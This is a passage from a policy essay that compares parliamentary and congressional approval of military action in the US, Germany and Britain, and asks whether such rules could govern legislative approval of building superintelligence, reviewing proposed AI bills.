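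Two bills first introduced in 2021, the National Security Powers Act in the Senate and its House counterpart, would make the cutoff automatic by barring money for any non-defensive hostilities without authorization. They would also limit unilateral defensive action to 20 days and define "hostilities". Just Security argues that an automatic cutoff would put the burden on the war's supporters, who would have to find a majority to release the money. Officials would also have a personal reason to obey, since a separate statute makes it illegal for them to spend money that Congress has not provided. Such a bill would be hard to enact, because a president who wants to keep his freedom to act can veto it too.

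### The right to go to court in Germany

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets one part of the state ask the Federal Constitutional Court to rule that another has infringed its rights, in a proceeding called *Organstreit*. A parliamentary group may bring such a case in its own name to defend the rights of the whole Bundestag. A group normally needs five percent of the members, about 32 in the present chamber, and must file within six months of the act it complains of. The FDP won the AWACS case this way.

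A single member of the Bundestag cannot bring such a case. In 2007 two members challenged the sending of Tornado reconnaissance aircraft to Afghanistan, and the Federal Constitutional Court rejected their application as inadmissible. The Left party's parliamentary group then brought a similar complaint, which the court rejected on the merits. American courts also turn away individual legislators, but the United States has no equivalent of the parliamentary group, which can represent parliament in court even when it is in opposition.

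The German procedure also has limits. It protects the rights of parliament, so a parliamentary group usually cannot use it to argue that an approved mission breaks international law. For this reason, the court refused in 2019 to examine the Left's challenge to the mission against the Islamic State group. The judges also do not order troops home. They declare that the government has violated the constitution and expect it to comply. The AWACS and Libya rulings came years after the flights had ended. The procedure mostly helps with later deployments, because a government that knows the opposition can sue has a reason to ask parliament first.

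Congress could not simply copy this. The law at issue in *Raines v. Byrd* allowed any member of Congress to challenge it in court, and the justices still held that the members who sued had no standing. A statute that gave the right to a whole chamber would be more likely to hold up in court, but the majority would decide whether to sue, and it would rarely do so if it supported the president.

### Enforcement against a developer

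Some of these obstacles would disappear if a company broke the rule. Judges routinely enforce statutes against companies, and the political question doctrine gives them little reason to decline. But the power of the purse would be much weaker, because a privately funded developer does not depend on Congress for money, although it might depend on government contracts.

The rule would be harder to enforce against a president who wanted the system built. The Justice Department might decline to enforce it, or the president might claim that national security exempted the project. Opponents in Congress would then need majorities to stop the project, as they did in 2026, unless the statute prohibited building superintelligence until Congress had voted for it. In that case, the developer's supporters would need the majorities. Someone outside the executive would also need standing to sue. The German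 rulings suggest that a final judgment could take four or five years, so the court's power to halt the work while it considered the case would matter more. The German judges declined to use that power over the AWACS flights.

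## Britain's unwritten rule since 2003

British courts offer opponents of a war even less help than American courts do. They have never reviewed a government's decision to go to war, and shortly before the invasion of Iraq they turned down a request from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament to review the case for invading. White attributes this to the judges' unwillingness to apply international law to such decisions and to the lack of any British law that would give them a standard. The British approval rule is a convention, so it lasts only as long as politicians accept it, and prime ministers have accepted less and less of it since 2018.

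### What makes a convention

The Victorian jurist A.V. Dicey called conventions "the morality of the constitution". Strong's *How (Not) to Kill a Constitutional Convention* uses a test from the later scholars Ivor Jennings and Geoffrey Marshall, under which a convention needs precedents, a reason for the rule, and a consensus among the people it governs that they have to follow it. Without that consensus there is only a practice, which politicians may drop when it stops being useful. A convention can therefore end without being repealed, when the politicians concerned stop believing they have to follow it.

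Bernard Jenkin, who chaired a 2019 Commons inquiry into Parliament's role in authorising military force, said the legitimacy of a decision to use force comes from the government's ability to command the confidence of the elected House (UK Parliament, *Parliament's role in authorising the use of military force should be strengthened*, 2019). That is a clear reason for a rule on war, but precedents and a consensus took longer to develop.

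### How governments made the rule

In 1991 John Major's government announced the start of the Gulf War on 17 January, and the Commons debated it four days later. Tony Blair set a precedent for asking the Commons first when he held a vote on Iraq in 2003. According to RUSI, he described the vote as "entirely symbolic", but that is hard to reconcile with his readiness to resign over it. For the next eight years no government asked the Commons to vote on a deployment, although British troops were fighting in Afghanistan. Blair's successor, Gordon Brown, considered a statute on parliamentary approval, but his government concluded in a 2009 report that one would be either "undesirably broad" or "insufficiently flexible". He proposed to strengthen the convention instead.

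In March 2011 David Cameron sent British aircraft to attack Muammar Qaddafi's forces in Libya over a weekend, then asked the Commons for its approval on the Monday and won easily. A United Nations resolution supported the action, and ministers said they had acted before the vote because Qaddafi's troops were advancing on Benghazi and civilians there were in danger. The vote helped to establish the rule, but it also showed that approval could come after the first strikes.

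The government put the rule into words in the same year, offering the Commons only a debate "before troops were committed", as quoted in Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?* The Cabinet Manual makes an exception for emergencies. The rule doesn't specify whether "troops" includes pilots, drones or an ally's bombers on a British runway. William Hague, the foreign secretary, promised in 2011 to make the convention a formal rule, but the government later dropped the idea.

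In 2013 Cameron lost a vote on military action in Syria and accepted the result, which made the convention look much stronger than its wording suggested. Strong wrote two years later that "no future British military deployment will achieve domestic legitimacy without MPs' express support". He expected governments to seek MPs' approval because refusing would damage them politically, and because avoiding a vote made sense only if they were likely to lose it.

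### How the exceptions grew

The government had already made exceptions by then. In 2013 it sent forces to Mali without asking the Commons, saying that it was answering an emergency request, that a Security Council resolution supported the operation, and that the British forces had no combat role. In 2015 it sent forces to Ukraine, again saying that they were not combat troops. Ministers also reserved the right to act first to prevent "an immediate humanitarian catastrophe" or to secure "a really important, unique British interest". Cameron's drone strikes of 2015 added an exception for operations that had to be quick and secret.

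Each of these exceptions was defensible, but no one outside the government had to agree that an operation qualified. In 2016 the government ruled out both legislation and a closer definition. *Mind the Gap*, published in 2017, reported a warning from academics and politicians that a government might be able to escape the convention simply by refusing to submit to it.

Theresa May tested this in April 2018, when she joined the United States and France in striking Syrian chemical weapons facilities. The Commons did not vote before or after the strikes. She cited the Easter recess, the need to prevent further suffering, and the security of the operation. The recess cannot have been decisive, since Cameron had recalled the Commons from its summer break in 2013 to debate a very similar plan. She was also unlikely to lose a vote, since several Conservatives who had rebelled in 2013 now said they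 had been wrong, and at least seven Labour members indicated they would have voted with her.

May narrowed the rule rather than describing the strikes as a single exception. She told the Commons that prior consultation suited "major deployments like the Iraq war", where the military build-up takes weeks. Strong points out that this test would not cover operations like those in Libya or against the Islamic State group. Under May's test, then, Cameron had not needed to hold any of his votes. The test would also reserve the vote for the operations that members find hardest to refuse, because the troops would already be in place, as in 2003.

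Theresa May suffered little political damage. According to The Independent, the Scottish National Party put forward its own motion for debate, but the Commons declined to censure her. Many of her critics supported the strikes, which were over and had gone well. Lagassé (2018) had expected the convention to cover strikes like these, and he began his assessment in *The United Kingdom's weakened war prerogative convention* with "So, I was wrong".

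Rishi Sunak went a little further over Yemen. On 11 January 2024 British and American aircraft attacked the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that had been firing on ships in the Red Sea, including a British warship. Sunak called the strikes limited and necessary self-defense, and said the country had to keep "the prerogative powers that allow the Executive to act in such emergencies". But ten countries had jointly warned the Houthis beforehand, and the Institute for Government notes that officials in London and Washington had been considering an attack for some days. The strikes continued in January and February, and Parliament could have voted between rounds. Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, was briefed before the first strikes and agreed that they complied with the convention.

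### British bases and the war on Iran

Prime Minister Starmer refused an American request to use British bases for the opening strikes of the US and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, after Iranian missiles and drones had hit several Gulf states, he accepted a new request, which the UK government (2026) described as having a "specific and limited defensive purpose". American aircraft could use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers.

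The next day in the Commons, a Labour member reminded Starmer that he had promised a vote on military action when he ran for the party leadership. According to the record on Westminster Brief, he answered that the promise referred to offensive action. He told another member that there was "no convention for a vote in relation to defensive action; only offensive action", and that there could not be one, because defensive action has to happen at very short notice.

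That is a good reason for sending up fighters to shoot down missiles, as he had done on the Saturday morning, but a weaker one for never holding a vote on the bases. The Cabinet Manual's exception is for emergencies, not for defense, so it no longer applies once the emergency is over. Cameron had similarly little time over Libya, but he held a vote two days after military action began. The House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service, had concluded from earlier cases that the government should seek prior approval for action that is offensive "and/or" premeditated. If either is enough, a planned defensive operation also needs a vote.

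The word "defensive" was also hard to apply. The government allowed strikes only on missile sites that Iran was using against countries outside the original conflict, so American aircraft could not fly from Britain under this permission to protect Israel or even American troops. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubted that anyone could sort Iran's missile sites this way during a war. One MP asked Starmer whether striking a battery that was firing at British bases would be offensive or defensive. He replied that the permission was legal because it was collective self-defense.

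On 20 March the government extended the permission to Iranian sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. According to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 23rd March 2026* (2026), the Liberal Democrat James MacCleary asked John Healey, the defense secretary, whether "defensive" now meant something different. Healey said the principles had not changed. Diane Abbott asked for a debate like the one on Iraq if Britain became more involved, and Healey repeated Starmer's assurance that the country would not be drawn into the wider war.

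On 20 February, before the war, a member asked the Ministry of Defence in a written question whether it would seek Parliament's approval before letting foreign forces launch operations from British air bases. According to Parallel Parliament's *Military Operations* (2026), the ministry replied on 24 March, more than three weeks after permission was given, that ministers consider such requests "on a case-by-case basis".

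In July, after the ceasefire collapsed, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, allowed the United States to use the bases for further strikes. *Burnham Lets Trump Use British Bases for Illegal War on Iran* (Carroll, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he decided after a briefing on a high-level meeting held before he took office. The American military said these strikes were meant to protect shipping, the purpose the British government had added in March. Iran's foreign ministry, quoted in Xinhua's *Tehran condemns London's decision to allow U.S. use of British bases* (2026), called the permission itself an act of aggression, citing a United Nations definition that covers lending territory for an attack.

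### Does the convention still exist?

Strong considers three explanations for what May did. The first is that there had never been a convention, only Cameron's personal habit. He thinks this unlikely, because the Cabinet Manual uses the word and May herself claimed to be "observing the convention", which would have been pointless if none existed. The second is that she ended the convention. He finds some evidence for this, chiefly her statement that it was "my responsibility as Prime Minister to make these decisions" and Parliament's to hold her to account afterward. He settles on the third, that she amended the convention by setting a new precedent, giving reasons for it, and avoiding censure, since in his view conventions let governments do whatever Parliament is willing to let them do.

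RUSI calls the rule a practice. It argues that Blair and Cameron held votes because their authority was weak, since Blair's party was split and Cameron's coalition would probably have collapsed without a vote. May and Sunak could expect to win, so they did not hold votes. This argument fits most cases, but it explains the votes of 2014 and 2015 less well. Cameron held those after his defeat in 2013, and Strong believes he felt morally obliged to, which suggests that at least one prime minister felt bound by the rule.

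The committee that Jenkin chaired was more hopeful in August 2019, sixteen months after May's strikes. It found a "clear expectation" in Parliament and the country that governments would seek approval in advance wherever possible. But a consensus requires ministers to share that expectation. White thinks governments will interpret the emergency exception so broadly that the convention becomes "almost without content".

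Strong's account best explains why prime ministers who avoid votes still claim to respect the convention, but the amended rule covers very little. Ministers have excluded non-combat missions, pilots in allied units, urgent or secret strikes, air campaigns without a large build-up, defensive action and the loan of bases. That leaves large, slow, offensive wars fought by British troops. A government planning one would probably want a vote for its own protection, as Blair did, so the convention would add little.

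### The case for a statute

After Starmer's statement, two MPs introduced bills to replace the convention with law. The Green MP Ellie Chowns introduced the *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* on 3 March 2026. It would require ministers to publish their reasons, their objective and a legal assessment before a deployment, and then to win a vote. Jeremy Corbyn introduced his Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill the next day. Both would apply to foreign forces using British bases, and Corbyn's would make ministers withdraw their permission if Parliament refused approval.

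Two Liberal Democrat bills were already before the House. The text of Richard Foord's *Military Action Bill* was published in March 2025, and Calum Miller's *Armed Forces (Deployment Outside the UK) Bill* was introduced that June. Both cover only British forces and would not have required a vote on the bases. They also exempt emergencies and treaty obligations, though some cases would need approval afterward.

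Supporters argue that a legal duty would be harder to reinterpret than a precedent. A prime minister who wanted May's narrower test would have to persuade Parliament to pass it, instead of announcing it after the strikes. But members introduce such bills without a speech, usually to make a point, and none of the four had moved beyond its first reading by early May 2026. Ministers can also block these bills. In 1999 Labour MP Tam Dalyell proposed a bill to require a vote before military action against Iraq. Because it affected the royal prerogative, the Commons could not debate it without the Queen's consent, and the government advised her to refuse, according to the encyclopedia article *UK parliamentary approval for military action*.

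Opponents of a war powers statute worry about the courts, and Strong warns that it could move political arguments about a war from the Commons to the judges. White thinks Parliament could prevent this by excluding judicial review, but then only MPs could enforce the law, as they do the convention. The German system is open to the same complaint, but its judges stop governments from defining their own exceptions. Britain would have to choose between keeping war out of the courts and having a rule that someone other than MPs can enforce.

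Military objections to requiring parliamentary approval concern speed and surprise. Nick Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, argued that operations depend on "secrecy, security and surprise", especially at the start. *Armed Forces (Deployment Outside the UK) Bill*, a law student's article from Queen Mary University of London, adds that allies value British units because they can act quickly. An emergency exemption with a vote afterward would address much of this, but Miller's bill doesn't define "emergency", so a prime minister could use the word as freely as before.

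Jenkin's committee had the same difficulty with definitions as Brown's government and advised against legislating for every conceivable scenario. It proposed a resolution of the House stating the duties of both sides. The proposal was not taken up, partly, Strong says, because a non-binding resolution would have changed little. White still recommends starting with a resolution, provided it gives members the government's full legal advice and the right to stop an operation already under way.

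RUSI doubts that even an act would bind a government with a solid majority, since Parliament can repeal any law. It thinks repeal would be no harder for such a government than ignoring the convention is now. But repeal seems harder, because May changed the convention in a statement about strikes that had already succeeded, whereas a government seeking repeal would have to pass a bill through both Houses and argue publicly about war powers in general, probably before the operation.

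A vote can also weaken accountability. *Written evidence from Professor Philippe Lagassé*, submitted to the 2019 inquiry, says that giving the Commons control might blur the government's responsibility for its policy. Blurred responsibility had already helped Labour at the 2005 election, because the Conservatives had supported the Iraq war.

Miller has also proposed a milder measure for the bases. UK Parliament's *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill* would have the Intelligence and Security Committee, a cross-party group that already sees secret material, oversee American operations from British territory. Members of Parliament could then hear from someone other than a minister whether the strikes were defensive, but would gain no power to stop them.

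A prime minister's promise to consult Parliament before anyone built superintelligence could be reinterpreted in the same way. If a rival abroad was building superintelligence, a government could describe a British system as defensive. Or it could apply the promise only to its own projects and let an American company train the system in data centers in Britain, much as Britain let American bombers fly from Fairford.

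## Whether approval rules change what governments do

How closely governments follow an approval rule does not show whether it prevents wars. The votes in Washington, Berlin and London do not show this either, because nobody knows what the same leaders would have done if they had not needed legislative approval. Political scientists have therefore compared democracies that have strong parliaments with those that have weak ones, and American presidents who faced friendly Congresses with those who faced hostile ones.

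### How many parliaments have a veto

Wagner, Peters and Glahn (2010), in *Parliamentary War Powers Around the World, 1989–2004. A New Dataset*, recorded whether each country's parliament could block a military deployment before it began. They included countries that had armed forces and scored at least 9 on an index of democracy running from −10 to 10. The dataset has one yes-or-no answer for each country in each year it qualified, covering 49 countries and 616 country-years.

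Parliaments in 21 of the 49 countries had such a veto at some point, and between 30% and 38% had one in any given year. Wagner and colleagues found that governments almost always respected the veto. They identified only one obvious violation, in 2004, when Chile sent troops to Haiti without asking its parliament. That count is probably too low, since it leaves out the German AWACS flights of 2003.

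The rules were also stable, with no change in 38 countries over the 16 years. Where a rule did change, parliament usually lost power. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia ended their parliaments' vetoes as they prepared to join NATO, and only Cyprus introduced one. NATO decides unanimously, and its officials worried that a national parliament might block a mission after all the governments had agreed to it. The four governments may also have used accession to escape their parliaments' control. Wagner and colleagues leave the cause open.

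Several other parliaments, including those of Poland, Portugal and Spain, have the right to declare war but no say over other uses of force. That right mattered when governments still declared war, but it now has almost no effect. An approval rule tied to a term that may go out of use could fail in the same way.

### Europe and the invasion of Iraq

In *»Kriegsspielverderber«?* (roughly, "Spoiling the war game?"), published in 2009, Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall asked whether countries with stronger parliaments fought less in the 2003 Iraq war. They compared the 15 members of the European Union with the ten countries about to join. They chose Iraq because public opinion was similar across these countries, so it could not easily explain why some governments joined the war and others did not. In a January 2003 poll, at least 60% of respondents in each country, and over 80% in most, opposed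 taking part without a United Nations mandate.

They sorted the parliaments into five levels of power and each country's part in the war into five levels, from nothing to ground combat troops. They then reduced both scales to two groups:

| Parliament | Sent troops | Logistical help only | Took no part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could veto a deployment, at least in some cases or afterward | 3 (Czech Republic, Denmark, Lithuania) | 9 | 5 | 17 |
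| Could not | 3 (Britain, Poland, Spain) | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Of the countries with strong parliaments, 18% (3 of 17) sent troops, compared with 38% (3 of 8) of those with weak ones. Dieterich and colleagues express this as an odds ratio of 2.8, meaning the odds of sending troops were 2.8 times as high in the weak group (3 to 5) as in the strong group (3 to 14). On the original five-level scales, the correlation was 0.38 in the direction they had predicted, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one.

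With so few countries, the result is fragile. If Spain had kept its support troops at home, the odds ratio would have fallen to about 1.6. If the six troop-sending countries were distributed at random among the 25, three or more would land in the weak group about 27% of the time. Dividing the scales at other points gave higher ratios, between 3.5 and 5.3, so the pattern doesn't depend on one choice of cutoff.

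It is harder to show that strong parliaments kept countries out of the war. Germany counts as a country with a strong parliament that sent no troops, but its government was a prominent critic of the war, so the Bundestag had no deployment to veto. France also criticized the war and sent no troops, although its parliament was in the weakest category. Denmark's parliament could have refused the deployment but approved it against public opinion. Dieterich and colleagues acknowledge that showing strong parliaments had held their governments back would require tracing the decisions in each country.

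External threat could also explain both the weak parliaments and the decisions to send troops. Peters and Wagner's *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* uses the 49-country data to show that democracies facing an external threat are less likely to give their parliaments a veto. Those countries might also have had their own reasons to join the war, such as keeping American protection.

Logistical help does not count as sending troops in this comparison. Fourteen of the 25 countries, including Germany and France, let the coalition use bases, ports or airspace. A veto over deploying a country's own soldiers did not restrict this kind of help, and neither did Britain's convention in 2026.

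### Presidents and hostile Congresses

Studies of the United States cover only one country but many more decisions. In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), Howell and Pevehouse counted how often presidents used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. They found that the number of major uses of force was clearly related to the party makeup of Congress, but found no such connection for minor ones. Their later book, *While Dangers Gather*, concludes that presidents use force less often when the other party controls Congress. When members debate a possible war, they show the president how they are likely to react if it goes badly, and an opposing majority can threaten a harsher reaction.

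*Congressional Opposition, the Economy, and U.S. Dispute Initiation, 1946-2000* uses similar data but reaches a different conclusion. It finds that during economic decline, presidents were more likely to start military disputes when they faced an opposition Congress. The proposed explanation is that such a Congress blocks a president's economic plans, so he looks for somewhere to show leadership without its approval. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one concerns major uses of force in general, while this one concerns military disputes, including small ones, during economic decline.

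A more serious problem is that foreign adversaries influence how often a president has reason to fight. If they behave more or less cautiously when Congress is hostile to the president, the number of wars will change even if the president's willingness to fight does not. *Opportunities and Presidential Uses of Force* uses a two-stage statistical model to correct for this. Its results challenge Howell and Pevehouse and favor the older theory that leaders use force to distract voters from trouble at home.

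Even if Howell and Pevehouse are right, they measured the effect of political opposition, not of a legal requirement. Their data begin 28 years before the War Powers Resolution, and a president can face a hostile Congress with or without such a rule.

Hulme (2025) argues in *War and Responsibility* that since Harry Truman entered the Korean War in 1950 without asking Congress, no president has begun a full-scale war without its authorization, though presidents have almost always begun smaller operations without it. Hulme explains both patterns by the blame that follows a failed war. A president who expects heavy casualties wants Congress to share the responsibility and will not risk the war without a vote. Members of Congress often favor a small operation but prefer not to vote on it, so that the president alone takes the blame if it fails.

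To test this, Hulme measured the sentiment of congressional floor speeches during nearly 200 crises. Presidents who acted without formal authorization almost always had informal support in Congress. The exceptions were isolated strikes and non-combat deployments that put few American lives at risk. In Lawfare, Hulme adds that presidents have often avoided using force because they lacked authorization or faced opposition in Congress.

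This is evidence that legislators influence war even when they don't vote, but it also makes the lack of a vote seem less of a problem than it may be. A speech commits a member to less than a vote does. A president can also shape what members say, because he controls much of the information they get.

The Iran war, which began eight months after Hulme's article appeared, is a hard test of its theory. If it counts as a full-scale war, it breaks a pattern that had lasted 75 years. Hulme could reply that the theory concerns wars with heavy American casualties, and that Trump chose an air and sea campaign that had killed 23 Americans by November. Congress also repeatedly declined to stop the war in its first months, as the theory would predict. But Trump resumed the bombing in July after both chambers had voted to end the war, which fits the theory less well, perhaps because fear of blame deters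 presidents from starting wars more than it persuades them to stop.

### Whether a vote changes public opinion

Hulme's argument assumes that a president gains something from a vote, and survey research supports this. Much of that research uses experiments that give randomly chosen groups different information about an operation and compare their support for it. In Hulme's summary, Douglas Kriner found that formal authorization brings presidents political benefits. Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found that Americans dislike presidents acting alone, most clearly when a president starts a military conflict. Dino Christenson and Kriner found that support for an operation can fall meaningfully when members of Congress call it unconstitutional.

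Such experiments can isolate the effect of a vote, which is very difficult with real wars. But they measure how people react to a description, and opinion about an actual war also depends on casualties, party loyalty and whether the war is going well. Legislators' criticism may carry less weight once a war is under way.

If a legislative vote raises public support for a war, an approval rule makes an unauthorized war politically riskier for the president and an authorized one easier to continue. With superintelligence, the second effect could be dangerous, because legislative approval might reassure the public without making the system any safer.

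The blame that Hulme describes would also be a weaker deterrent. It deters presidents because voters and legislators can punish them after a defeat. A company's executives do not face voters, and if a failure caused human extinction, as some signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence fear, no one would be alive to punish those responsible.

### The refusals that nobody sees

All of these studies face the same difficulty. A government that expects its parliament to refuse will usually not ask, so voting records omit the cases where the rule works best.

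Suppose a government considers 20 missions over several years. It drops 5 because it expects parliament to refuse them, then requests approval for the other 15 and gets it every time. Its official approval rate is 100%, although the rule changed the outcome in a quarter of the cases. A second government that considered only 15 missions, with a parliament that would have approved anything, would have the same official record.

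Suppose a government puts the chance of approval at *p*, expects a benefit *B* from an approved mission, and expects political damage *C* from a public refusal. Asking is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a refusal would hurt four times as much as an approval would help, the government asks only when it thinks its chance is better than 80%. Even a parliament that disliked many missions would then approve most of the requests it received. Refusals would happen mainly when governments had misjudged their chances, as David Cameron did in 2013.

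Governments can often predict whether parliament will approve a military mission from the number of seats each party holds. *Introducing the Parliamentary Deployment Votes Database* (Ostermann and Wagner, 2023) covers 1,022 votes on military missions in 21 countries between 1990 and 2019, with the positions of 301 parties. Support was lowest on the radical left, higher among green and social democratic parties, and highest among liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats. The radical right fell somewhere between the radical left and the center. Parties in government were also more likely to vote yes.

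Ostermann and Wagner also found that support for missions had grown over time. This could mean that parties have become more willing to use force or that governments have learned to request only what will pass, and vote counts are not enough to tell which.

*The Bundestag as champion of parliamentary control of military missions* describes the Bundestag as an exceptionally powerful and active parliament, yet the Bundestag's own table of government requests up to 2018 contains no refusals. Critics can read this as evidence of a rubber stamp. Defenders can reply that the governing parties settle their disagreements before the cabinet makes a request, so the cabinet never requests missions that lack a majority.

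The table supports neither reading. The concessions the Greens obtained in 2001 show that the need for votes can change a mission's terms. The AWACS flights show that a government can also go ahead with a mission without asking for consent. If the first government in the example had gone ahead with 2 of its 5 doubtful missions by claiming they needed no vote, its approval rate would still be 100%.

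A few near-refusals are visible because leaders had already announced their plans, as Barack Obama had over Syria. For most dropped missions, researchers would need cabinet papers or candid interviews, which become available late or not at all. The four countries that gave up their vetoes joined NATO at about the same time, which would have changed the missions their governments considered anyway, so comparing their behavior before and after doesn't isolate the effect of the veto.

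The problem would be worse for superintelligence, because a legislature might receive only one or a few requests, too few to judge its rule by an approval rate. It could learn something by requiring developers to report projects they had planned and then withdrawn or scaled down, though a developer might leave out the most embarrassing ones.

### What approval costs

Parliaments also affect missions that go ahead. *Peaceful legislatures?*, a comparison of Germany and Italy after the Cold War, finds that parliaments influence how many troops a government sends and what those troops may do, including their rules of engagement. In the invented example, the government might have cut the troop numbers in 6 of its 15 approved missions to win votes. That would be an effect of the rule, but not necessarily a good one, because a smaller force with tighter orders is less likely to widen a war but may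 also be less able to protect itself or finish its task.

*Parliamentarizing war*, a study of Canadian votes, lists slower decisions as a possible drawback of giving parliament more power over deployments. Many countries where parliament has a veto have tried to limit the delay through exemptions. Ireland's government can send up to 12 soldiers without a vote, and Switzerland exempts small, short deployments. Other countries let the government act first in certain cases but require it to bring the troops home if parliament does not agree in time. According to Wagner and colleagues, the limit was 20 days in Japan and 60 in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

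Austria reduces the delay in another way, by having a committee of 32 members decide on deployments instead of the whole chamber. Parties are represented on the committee in proportion to their seats. In urgent cases the chancellor and the ministers concerned can act if they all agree, but they must inform the committee at once, and it can cancel the mission within two weeks. This is quicker than a full debate, but the public hears much less about the decision.

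The greatest harm from approval rules may come from missions that never happen. Most of the statistical studies count uses of force, which does not reveal whether the 5 missions that the invented government dropped were reckless invasions or interventions that would have stopped a massacre. Dieterich and colleagues chose a war that large majorities opposed, so staying out was at least what voters wanted. When the public is divided or indifferent, a parliament that makes war less likely could be preventing a mistaken war or blocking a justified one.

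## How far building superintelligence resembles going to war

Votes on war are a useful guide to authorizing superintelligence only if the two decisions are alike in relevant ways. Few people writing AI legislation have compared the two. Several proposals would give Congress a role in controlling advanced AI, but none of the main ones would have it vote on whether a particular company may build a superintelligent system.

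### What AI proposals ask of Congress

Congress would have to pass at least one law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that agencies can regulate some uses of AI, such as those in aircraft or medical devices, but that none has authority to restrict the most advanced models themselves. The proposals differ in what Congress would still decide after the first law.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March. It would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress enacted laws that met a list of conditions, including a law that expressly ended the moratorium. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses, and a right for local communities to reject a data center. If Congress did nothing, the halt would continue, much as a German military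 deployment must wait for the Bundestag's approval.

But Congress would be voting on terms for a whole industry, and it could meet every condition without discussing superintelligence. Developers could also keep using the data centers they already have. ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence outright, points out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that better algorithms let existing sites run more powerful models and that companies could build abroad. The bill partly addresses building abroad by banning exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

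In September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office promised to "permanently ban" developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years.

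The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then submit their plans to the department before development and need its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress would vote once, and officials who answer to the president would decide when the pause ended.

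A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban by ordinary law. Congress would then be voting on whether to allow superintelligence, but the sponsors' summary describes no procedure for that vote, such as what a developer would have to disclose first. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

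The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked for less in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on request. Refusing would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. It would also develop options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely. Congress would be better informed, but it would have no say over whether superintelligence is built unless it passed another law.

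Only O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, wants Congress to approve individual systems. Under the plan, Congress would by default ban the government from using AI for functions it could easily abuse, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions. To use a system for one of these functions, the president would have to submit a detailed proposal with test results and safeguards, and Congress would have to pass an ordinary law after negotiating over the proposal.

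O'Keefe compares this approval to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If a few AI systems could do the work of whole departments, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of a department's head. Legislators can also judge one system more easily than write rules for everything it might do. The approval would resemble a German mandate, except that Congress could amend the terms. But the plan would not restrain the building of superintelligence, because it does not cover private companies and it approves testing and development in advance. O'Keefe's reason for the advance approval is that the executive cannot describe a system to Congress until it has developed one.

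| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would lift the prohibition | If Congress did nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centers | Laws that meet the listed conditions | The halt would continue |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, permanently; other advanced AI, for a time | Repeal; for the pause, the new department's rules | The ban would stay, but the pause could end |
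| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Releasing an advanced system without joining the testing program | Joining the program | The program would lapse after seven years |
| O'Keefe's plan | Government use of AI in sensitive functions | A law approving one system | The system would stay out of use |

No one appears to have proposed war powers as the model for a vote on building superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest. It suggests that Congress tighten its control over first strikes, so that other countries have less reason to fear what the United States would do with advanced AI. This rule would govern the use of weapons that AI had made possible, not the decision to build the AI.

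*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, a 2023 essay in The New Republic, used war powers to argue that the president could put government directors on the boards of AI companies without asking Congress first. It responded to the steel seizure case by arguing that steel mills did not threaten the existence of the state. That response concerns the size of the danger, whereas the Supreme Court objected that Congress had not approved the seizure. Borrowing from the law of war therefore carries a risk, since calling superintelligence a matter of war could strengthen the president's claim to decide alone.

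### Secrecy, urgency and momentum

With both war and superintelligence, the people seeking approval hold most of the evidence. If the government took over some of the work on superintelligence, Congress might know even less. Patell and Guest expect that weapons derived from advanced AI might fall under Special Access Programs, which the Pentagon uses to protect its most sensitive projects. For some of these programs, the defense secretary can restrict information to the leaders and a few staff of the defense and intelligence committees. Most members of Congress would then be voting without being allowed to read about the project.

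Claims of urgency are already common. According to Roll Call, Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. In war, leaders usually say they have only days to act. The AI race has gone on for years, which leaves time for a vote but also lets an executive claim at any moment that there is no time for one.

Momentum toward superintelligence might be harder to resist than momentum toward war. Tony Blair's government had to order the military build-up that made it hard for members of Parliament to vote against the Iraq war in 2003, whereas AI companies are building up without any government order. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade, and that several corporate projects already aimed to eventually build superintelligence.

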